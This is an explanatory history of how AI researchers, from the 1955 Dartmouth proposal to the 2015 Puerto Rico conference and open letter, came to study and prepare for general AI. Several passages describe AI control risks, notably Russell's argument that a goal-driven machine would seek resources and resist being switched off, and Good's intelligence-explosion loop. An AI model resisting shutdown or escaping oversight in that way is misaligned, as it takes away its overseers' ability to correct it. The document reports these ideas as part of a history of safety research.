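# Why AI researchers began to plan for the near-term arrival of general AI

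## What did AI's founders expect, and why did later researchers stop planning for it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people. Its founders, who named the field in 1955, wanted machines with the whole range of human mental ability, and several expected such machines within decades. From the mid-1970s until about 2010, most of their successors treated that goal as too remote to prepare for. Between 2009 and 2015, leading researchers came to accept that success was likely enough to deserve some study in advance, and from about 2020 many began to treat it as likely within years.

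General AI (also artificial general intelligence, or AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so a forecast means little without the one it used. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a stricter milestone used in a series of surveys of AI researchers, arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the year in which a stated milestone arrives. People often shorten a timeline to its median, the year by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. But two people who share a median of 2060 may disagree about whether the chance within ten years is 1% or 15%, and the ten-year chance is what bears on whether to prepare now.

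A researcher can ignore the prospect of general AI, and choose problems and grants as though it will not arrive within their career. Or they can insure against it by doing some early study, because the stakes are large even if the chance looks small. Planning on it goes further, and means arranging research, budgets and laws around its arrival within some number of years. People can expect general AI without planning for it, as the field's founders did. They expected it sooner than almost anyone after them until recently, but hardly prepared for its consequences.

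### What the founders predicted

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), a request for money to hold a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, wrote it with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They proposed that ten men spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

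The group promised a "significant advance" on one or more of the problems in one summer, though people sometimes say it promised to solve AI in that time. It gave no date for a machine with human abilities. The group's optimism shows more in its view of the main obstacle. It allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the main difficulty was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

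Predictions with dates soon followed. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped write a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and on 14 November 1957 Simon gave their joint address at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. They published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes a long extract. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. They also made a much bigger prediction, that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind, but for that they gave only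 "a visible future". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the address.

In his best-known forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, found the surrounding passage less sweeping. In it, Simon divided work between people and machines by comparative advantage, and expected people to keep jobs on rough terrain, some kinds of unprogrammed problem-solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, and on the economics that seems right, since under HLMI machines would be the cheaper choice for every job. But Simon did expect machines to be technically capable of all human work by about 1980, and they were not.

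Minsky said in 1961, at the age of 33, that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within a lifetime, and wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser quotes both statements in context, and neither is in doubt. A third quotation is less reliable. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine feature about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who helped run the robot project, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The three-to-eight-year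 prediction is therefore too unreliable to use as evidence of what Minsky expected, and the milder prediction that Darrach attributed to unnamed colleagues, "give us 15 years", is not much more reliable.

Minsky later recalled that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy that, with hard work, building an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. He may have, but the earliest version of that estimate Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, when the mood had already changed.

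Even the Dartmouth four did not all share the optimism. Shannon wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines getting smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if anyone ever had to face it. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. The wider profession seems to have stood somewhere between the optimists and the skeptics. Donald Michie of Edinburgh polled computer scientists in 1972, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that their answers were apparently less optimistic than the well-known statements by individuals.

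### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good considered what would happen after the founders succeeded. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

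Good also addressed an objection from the physicist B. V. Bowden, who had asked on British television in 1962 why anyone would build a machine as intelligent as a man when there is an easier way to make human brains. He replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, so there would be little reason to stop at the human level. The weaker part of his argument is the loop, in which better designers keep producing better designs. Good thought this unquestionable, and did not consider whether each round of improvement might be harder than the one before.

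His predicted dates moved later over time. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the century. By 1970 he had settled on about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

Good wrote in his first sentence that human survival depends on the *early* construction of such a machine, and he did not conclude that anyone should slow down. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that he was unsure whether the value was positive or negative. He left control as a proviso and turned to his main subject, how a brain-like network might store and recall meaning.

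Almost nobody acted on the argument. Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. It did reach the popular press through Darrach, who quoted Minsky as warning that if computers once got control, people might never get it back. Darrach reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted the problem solved before computers ran anything essential to society, but that the project they had just begun was to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. These reports call for the same caution as the rest of his article.

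### How expectations collapsed

Many early programs worked by search. Given a position in a game or a half-finished proof, a program listed the possible next steps, then the steps that could follow each of those, and looked for a sequence that ended well. Minsky went through the arithmetic for chess in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH. A player has about 30 possible replies to any move, so looking two moves ahead means considering roughly a thousand possibilities, four moves a million, and six a billion. In general, *b* choices at each of *d* steps give *b* to the power *d* sequences to examine. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware does little against it, because a computer a thousand times as fast can look only two moves further ahead.

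Researchers limited the search with heuristics, rules of thumb about which branches of the search tree were worth exploring, and Minsky remembered ten years of interesting discoveries about how to prune it. But people had to write these rules separately for each subject, and the rules that made a program good at chess didn't help it in chemistry.

The programs also lacked common sense. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary, who had a little lamb, did not have it for lunch. Any child knows a vast number of such facts that nobody has written down, and no one knew how a program should pick out the one it needed. Machine translation failed for much the same reason. Shannon had suspected in 1963 that good translation would need at least a primitive notion of meaning. In 1966 an official American committee reported that there had been no machine translation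 of general scientific text and that none was likely soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for the work.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, that such failures were to be expected. He claimed that people see what matters in a situation before they apply any rule, rather than thinking by searching through explicit rules, and that they cope with ambiguity that programs of the period had to remove first. He concluded that programs' success on small, tidy problems was no sign that they would soon succeed on large, untidy ones. The AI community hardly responded. Muehlhauser expected to side with the field against Dreyfus, but after reading the report he judged its criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote loosely that something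 was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument covered only computers programmed in the style of the time.

The official verdict on AI came from Britain, where the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, faced a growing number of applications for AI grants. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, to survey the field. McCarthy remarked in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with it. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists.

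Lighthill found some respectable progress in automation for particular purposes and in computer models of the brain and mind. He criticised the work on general-purpose robots and problem-solvers that was supposed to join these two areas into one science. He blamed its lack of progress on a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion, and found that programs did well only when their designers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. After some twenty-five years, the best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club. A general-purpose program, the field's long-term goal, seemed "as remote as ever".

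Lighthill admired the best counter-example to his argument, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It had restored the optimism of some researchers who had been losing heart. But Lighthill pointed out that it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to sustain a slow conversation about blocks, and that a wider subject would run into the combinatorial explosion. He also had letters from scientists who still thought in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000. He suggested comparing these predictions with the results of earlier ones.

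The next quarter-century proved him right on the main question, but some of his narrower judgements turned out to be wrong. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", yet by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. In the same volume, the experimental psychologist Stuart Sutherland made the fair objection that finding out which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour was a scientific aim in its own right and needed no justification as a bridge between other fields.

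The survey still led British academics and their funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade, and by one account the government ended support for it at all but two universities. In the United States, Congress had pushed DARPA, the defence agency that funded much of the field's research, towards projects with a direct military purpose, and the agency's spending on AI fell around the same time.

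Researchers did not return to the goal of general AI when funding recovered, which is evidence against the idea that they gave it up because the money ran out. Nils Nilsson, who had helped lead the Shakey project, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The boom rested on expert systems, programs that captured the decision rules of human specialists in one narrow job. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser looked for signs that the excitement was about human-level machines and found few.

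Even so, researchers who remembered the 1960s were uneasy. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", and urged colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public. A winter did follow. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, DARPA cut its AI budget again soon afterwards, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national plan to build intelligent computers, ended in 1992 well short of its aims.

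### The retreat to narrow problems

By then caution had become a professional norm. McDermott had written in 1976 that AI was always "on the border of respectability", and so on the border of crackpottery. A researcher who talked about human-level machines risked sounding like Simon in 1957 and losing the next grant. Narrow problems didn't carry those risks, because a team working on speech recognition or handwritten digits could report an error rate, lower it the following year, and show a funder the difference. General intelligence had no agreed test, so no one could say whether a given year had brought it any closer.

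Nilsson wrote in 1995 that sometime in the 1970s the field had stopped trying to develop general problem-solvers and turned to "expert programs", partly because the general problem was "very hard". McCarthy said at a conference in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than the founders had thought.

The evidence supported that much, but many researchers also behaved as though general AI must be too far off to be worth thinking about. The failed predictions did not justify this. Simon and Minsky had not known when general AI would arrive, but that did not mean anyone else knew it was far off.

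Some people continued to discuss human-level AI at the edges of the field and outside it. One search for published forecasts by individuals found only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when it would match the brain's estimated power. Moravec worked within the profession, as a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, but the topic was largely outside it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument at length in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought similar extrapolations to a wide audience in a series of books.

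Enthusiasts met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, and people from this circle made 18 of the 65 forecasts in the same collection. They are probably overrepresented, because the contractors who assembled the forecasts were working with an institute that one of the lists' regular participants had co-founded. Muehlhauser thinks a search through machine-learning circles might have found a rather different set.

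In the 2000s a small group of computer scientists tried to revive the original goal, which "artificial intelligence" had meant in 1955, under a new name. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published a collection called *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, using a phrase that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested to Goertzel. The first conference on the subject met in Memphis the following year. Most of the profession paid little attention, although its standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had since 1995 included a short passage near the end on what would happen if the field succeeded.

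## What changed in the profession between 2009 and 2015?

Russell and Norvig titled their passage "What if we do succeed?", an idea they took from David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*. In the novel, someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right, and none of them seems to have thought about it. Russell and Norvig wrote that the prospect of success could confuse AI researchers in the same way. They added "Something to think about, anyway" after mentioning two futurists, Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who had suggested that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created a higher intelligence.

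Russell, a professor at Berkeley, showed the passage again twenty years later in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a talk he gave in January 2015 at a private conference in Puerto Rico. Leading researchers had formally discussed the question once before, in 2009, and had come away mostly unworried. Some of them also attended the Puerto Rico conference, where the mood was different.

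### The 2008–09 panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, all prominent in machine learning or robotics, and David Waltz, who had made one of the few forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. The panel was to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, including machines that matched or surpassed human intelligence, and to respond to worries that people might lose control of them. AAAI traced those worries to Good and Vinge.

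In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said he felt the society would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati", whose ideas reminded him of the Rapture. So the panel began largely as a reply to outsiders, though the newspaper described its members as both impressed and alarmed by advances in AI.

After several months of calls and emails, 19 of the panel's members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. In the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) warned against taking the parallel too far. The biologists had suddenly gained a new ability and had already halted some experiments. AI, by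 contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

The panel had three subgroups. David McAllester, a machine learning theorist, chaired the one on pace, concerns and control, which reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a coming "singularity" (Vinge's term for the point at which machines outthink people and change becomes too fast to foresee), and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to more immediate problems.

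Milind Tambe's subgroup took up those nearer problems and wanted more research on protecting privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning, and on smooth handovers between automated systems and people. Its members also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims over a long period and then acted in secret. They knew of no such case, but recommended work on defences before one appeared. AAAI had originally asked this subgroup to study the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, but Horvitz and Selman's report contains no estimate of when human-level AI might arrive. Waltz's subgroup considered ethics and law, including who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people would react to machines that expressed feelings they didn't have.

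Although the panel was skeptical, it recommended some research on control. Its members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion, distinguish different kinds, and find out how likely each was. These recommendations were a small precaution, but the panel also planned to reassure the public about the same outcomes, and nobody attached money or a deadline to the research.

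McAllester was less skeptical than the report. He told the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines could outthink people within the next couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually. He expected computers that people could easily talk to, which the public would first notice as better automated helplines, and later a "chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly built a better version of itself. Fortnow, who reported McAllester's views in *The Singularity* (2009), disagreed because he believed that people think in ways no computer ever can. Mitchell told the *Times* that he had gone to the meeting thinking Kurzweil's predictions were far off. The meeting made him want to be more outspoken, especially about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

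Panel members briefed their colleagues in July 2009 at IJCAI, the field's main international conference. A 2012 collection of essays on the singularity reprinted the report, still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

### Why Selman thought opinion had shifted

Selman also spoke in Puerto Rico. In the slides of his talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the 2009 panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He didn't put a number on that fraction, and his impression is weaker evidence than a survey would be. But he listed his reasons, and he is a better witness to the change than someone who had been worried all along, because he had co-written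 the skeptical report.

The main change was that machine perception had started to work, after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning that needed a description of the scene, but for the most part nothing could supply one. Selman gave the example of Stanley, Thrun's driverless car of 2005, which he described as driving around "blind". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could connect them to all the older methods, so Selman expected gains well beyond perception.

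The advances came from deep neural networks. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple connected units, and a deep one has many layers. The network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections to reduce its errors, rather than following rules that people wrote.

Speech recognition was an early success for deep networks. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) summarised results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. On recorded telephone conversations, the established statistical method had a word error rate of 27.4% after training on 309 hours of speech, while a deep network trained on the same recordings had an error rate of 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. Other gains were smaller. On broadcast news the error rate fell only from 18.8% to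 17.5%, and on YouTube videos the network still had an error rate of 47.6%.

Progress on images was faster. In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs and then labelled new ones, choosing among 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per picture, and it counted as an error if all five were wrong. The best entry of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, according to the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In 2012 a deep network won with 16.4%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes the network, which had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable parameters. By 2014 the winning error rate was 6.7%. The organisers changed some of the categories before 2012, but they kept the contest the same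 size throughout and didn't change the data after that, so an easier test doesn't explain the fall in errors.

A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The winning program was therefore still slightly worse than a person when Selman spoke. The contest's winner first beat the human error rate later in 2015, with 3.57%.

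DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 with the aim of building general AI, joined perception to action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on seven video games of the kind people played at home around 1980. A network received the last four frames of the screen, the changes in the score and the set of possible joystick moves. Nobody told it the rules. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means finding out by trial and error which actions bring reward. For each move *a* in each situation *s*, the network estimated a value *Q*, the total score that would follow if it played as well as possible from then on, with later points counting for less. Correct estimates have to satisfy this equation:

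$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward for the move, *s′* is the situation that follows, *a′* is any move available there, and *γ* is a number below one that discounts future rewards. 𝔼 means the average over the possible outcomes. A move is worth the points it earns now plus the discounted value of the best move after it. During training, the program compared its estimate for a move with the right-hand side of the equation and adjusted the connections to bring the two closer. Learning from successive frames in order works badly because they look so alike, so the team stored past play and trained the program on random samples.

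The method Mnih and colleagues used beat all earlier ones on six of the seven Atari games, and beat an expert human player on three. Most programs of the 1960s had depended on rules that people wrote separately for each subject, whereas Mnih and colleagues used the same design and settings for every game. About twenty years earlier, a program had used a similar method to reach a superhuman level at backgammon, but attempts to do the same in chess and Go were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. The results with one design on seven games made that conclusion harder to believe. Still, a network had to learn each game from scratch. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

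Selman also saw deep learning as evidence for what he called Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly the view that AI had mainly been short of computing power. He pointed out that the core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work well. The field hadn't predicted this, and many researchers had moved away from neural networks in the meantime. In 1955, the Dartmouth founders had held nearly the opposite view, that the main difficulty was knowing how to write the programs.

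The speech results only partly support the hypothesis. Hinton and colleagues wrote that the hardware of two decades earlier had been inadequate for training deep networks on large amounts of data, and that graphics processors now sped up training by ten to a hundred times. But they also considered the earlier learning algorithms inadequate, and gave part of the credit to better ones. So more computing power was necessary but probably not enough. The successes were also mostly in perception, and in 2015 there was little evidence on whether the same approach would produce reasoning or common sense.

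The necessary data often came from large numbers of people. Crowdsourced workers had labeled more than 14 million pictures for ImageNet, and Selman listed such crowdsourced data as another reason for faster progress, because machines need to learn how people categorize the world.

His last reason was the arrival of large engineering teams and strong commercial interests, at a scale "never seen before in our field". He named Google, Facebook, Baidu and the IBM team behind Watson, a question-answering system. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, its largest European acquisition up to then, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). By the time of the conference, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the three designers of the 2012 ImageNet network, worked at Google, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, ran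 Facebook's AI laboratory.

In his slides, Russell explained why firms were suddenly so interested in AI. Once a product such as speech recognition is good enough for people to use, even small further improvements are worth billions. A company could therefore spend heavily on AI without expecting general AI, so the spending is better evidence that progress would continue than of what firms believed it would lead to. DeepMind's founders, however, were aiming for general AI, and after Google bought the company, one of them, Demis Hassabis, led Google's work towards it.

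In his slides, Selman was careful to present it as a hypothesis that combining perception, learning, inference and planning would be a "game changer." He listed common sense among the important unknowns and gave an example from Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but no one knew how to give a machine the knowledge it would need to work that out. Papert's program had much the same difficulty with Mary and her lamb.

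### Russell's campaign and the events of 2014

Russell, who had not been on the 2009 panel, organised and chaired a discussion at IJCAI in Beijing in August 2013 under a version of his old question, "What if we succeed?" Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that they had wondered whether anyone would come on a Friday afternoon with no research talks left. The hall was full, with a bigger audience than many of the conference's main lectures had drawn. The speakers argued about whether humanity ever really faces threats to its existence. Thrun, who had been on the 2009 panel, was extremely optimistic. As Bryson remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had.

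Bryson would have called the topic AI ethics, but Russell resisted the label. He explained why in the 2015 talk by comparing the problem of control to containment in fusion research. Nobody regards containment as the ethics of fusion, because a reactor that can't contain its fuel doesn't work. He argued that making sure AI is beneficial should likewise be an intrinsic part of the field.

The subject reached a much wider audience in 2014. That spring Russell published a short newspaper article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that it might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They also imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity hardly preparing. Russell repeated both points in Puerto Rico,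 where his slide showed humanity answering the aliens with an out-of-office message.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book discusses how machines that far exceed human intelligence might come about and how difficult they would be to control. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) noted that people had previously discussed the long-term risks of AI mostly in conference papers, edited collections and journalists' books, and judged Bostrom's treatment clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of these. The book and the review made the subject more respectable, though neither contained new experimental results. At the same time, the ImageNet and Atari results were giving researchers their own reasons to think about it.

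### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute hosted the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn (a founding engineer of Skype) and three others had founded the non-profit the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology. About 80 people came. The organisers kept the press out, and participants agreed not to publish each other's remarks without permission.

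The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows how much the range of respectable discussion had widened. The 2009 panel had left the timing of human-level AI out of its report. The San Juan conference spent a whole morning on how and when it might come, with Hassabis and Mitchell among the speakers. In an evening session, Selman, Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Vinge, whose writings AAAI had mentioned in 2009 as one source of the anxieties its panel was to assess, joined the discussion afterwards.

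Comparing the two meetings is a weak way to measure how far researchers changed their minds, though. Only five of the 25 panel members appear among the participants in San Juan: Dietterich, Mitchell, Selman, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes. Horvitz was on the organising committee. The other guests included DeepMind's three founders and several people who had worked on the dangers of AI for years, and the institute that invited them was itself worried about those dangers. The mood therefore differed partly because different people attended. In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone there had signed an open letter by the end. The organisers had an obvious interest in presenting the conference that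 way, but the letter's signatures are public.

Selman told the audience that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done". He thought the biologists of 1975 had faced an easier problem, because their experiments posed an immediate danger that physical containment could largely address. He could imagine AI researchers agreeing to ban lethal autonomous drones, but thought it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomous systems that driverless cars need. He considered it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs that would monitor them as they ran.

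### What the signers agreed to

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asked only for more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its signers agreed that AI research was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. Because the possible benefits were huge, they thought it important to study how to obtain them while "avoiding potential pitfalls". They believed that researchers could already do useful work on this, and an attached document on research priorities gave examples.

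The text doesn't mention general AI, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and the signers didn't ask anyone to slow down. Its tone is cheerful, and the signers held out the hope of ending disease and poverty. *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article, contrasts it with the letter that the same institute published in March 2023, which warned of an "out-of-control race" among AI laboratories.

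Russell was as cautious about dates in his slides for the conference. He listed "It's right around the corner" as a misconception about the subject, and wrote that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was imminent. He argued that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict, and that a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term" was reason enough to start work.

People with very different timelines could therefore sign. The signers included LeCun, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Norvig, Etzioni, Musk and Hawking, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who were already researching how to control advanced AI. The institute's list of prominent signers includes eight members of the 2009 panel, among them both of the panel's chairs. Signing showed that they thought early research was worthwhile, but not when they expected general AI, or whether they expected it at all.

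Horvitz and Selman had recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems in 2009, and the letter's signers wrote that considerations like their own had motivated that panel. The 2015 request essentially expanded a recommendation that the panel had made in passing. By then, however, it was the leading request in a public appeal backed by the heads of the main laboratories, and nobody was proposing to reassure the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely.

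The letter had a little over 70 signers on 11 January 2015, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which helped to support the conference, reproduced it in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 8,000 people had signed by the autumn, and the count later passed 11,000. AAAI's magazine printed it in December 2015 as a letter to the editor and listed the first ten signers as its authors, including Russell, Horvitz, Selman and DeepMind's three founders. Writers sometimes date the letter to October 2015 because its page on the institute's website now shows 28 October, probably because the institute relaunched the site that autumn.

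Musk announced at the end of the conference that he would give the institute $10 million for the kind of research the letter described. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The institute received nearly 300 applications, and on 1 July 2015 it announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, who had both sat on the 2009 panel, received grants.

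## Why prepare for something that may be decades away?

Part of Musk's $10 million went to research on controlling machines that nobody yet knew how to build. The research priorities document that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter gives the reasons for starting so early. Russell wrote it with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Much of the document concerns problems that were already near, such as who pays when a driverless car crashes. The long-term part needed more justification, because it would be useful only if somebody built general AI.

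### The insurance argument

The three authors first argued that the effects could be very large. They wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with much more of it. In his Puerto Rico slides, Russell explained why the effects could also be terrible. He worried that a machine might be extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want, much as King Midas was granted the golden touch he asked for. Such a machine could be dangerous without being malevolent, because a competent decision-maker with almost any goal does better if it keeps running and has more money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off.

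"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" noted that researchers' estimates of the chance of building general AI varied widely. It gave no estimate of its own, but said few would argue with great confidence that the chance was negligible, given the track record of such predictions. It cited two examples. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, arguably the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron that breaks up one atom releases more neutrons, which break up others. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, six years before a spacecraft flew past Venus.

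Two hand-picked examples can't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Plenty of things that experts called impossible have stayed impossible, and most of the famous failed predictions in AI, such as Simon's, were too optimistic. But the examples only needed to show that an expert's confidence is a poor reason for putting the chance at practically zero. I. J. Good's and Simon's missed dates support that too, because they show how little anyone knew about timing. None of this evidence helps anyone choose between a 5% chance and a 50% chance.

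The remaining premise concerns lead time, the years research needs before anyone can use its results. Russell argued in his slides that a field needs time to develop shared concepts and professional standards, and even more time to set up global regulation if it turns out to need it. Meanwhile, commercial and military momentum would grow. He cited biology as a field where scientists had successfully restrained their own research, and it also shows how slow the process is. Biologists agreed on their first rules at Asilomar in 1975, and in 2010 a US presidential commission was still considering how the government should oversee synthetic biology.

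Russell's comparison with imaginary aliens due in 30 to 50 years supports the same point, since few people would think it sensible to ignore them for the first 29. But the aliens are definitely coming, and general AI might never arrive. The comparison is therefore a good answer to people who thought a distant date was enough reason to do nothing, but it doesn't address doubts that general AI would come at all.

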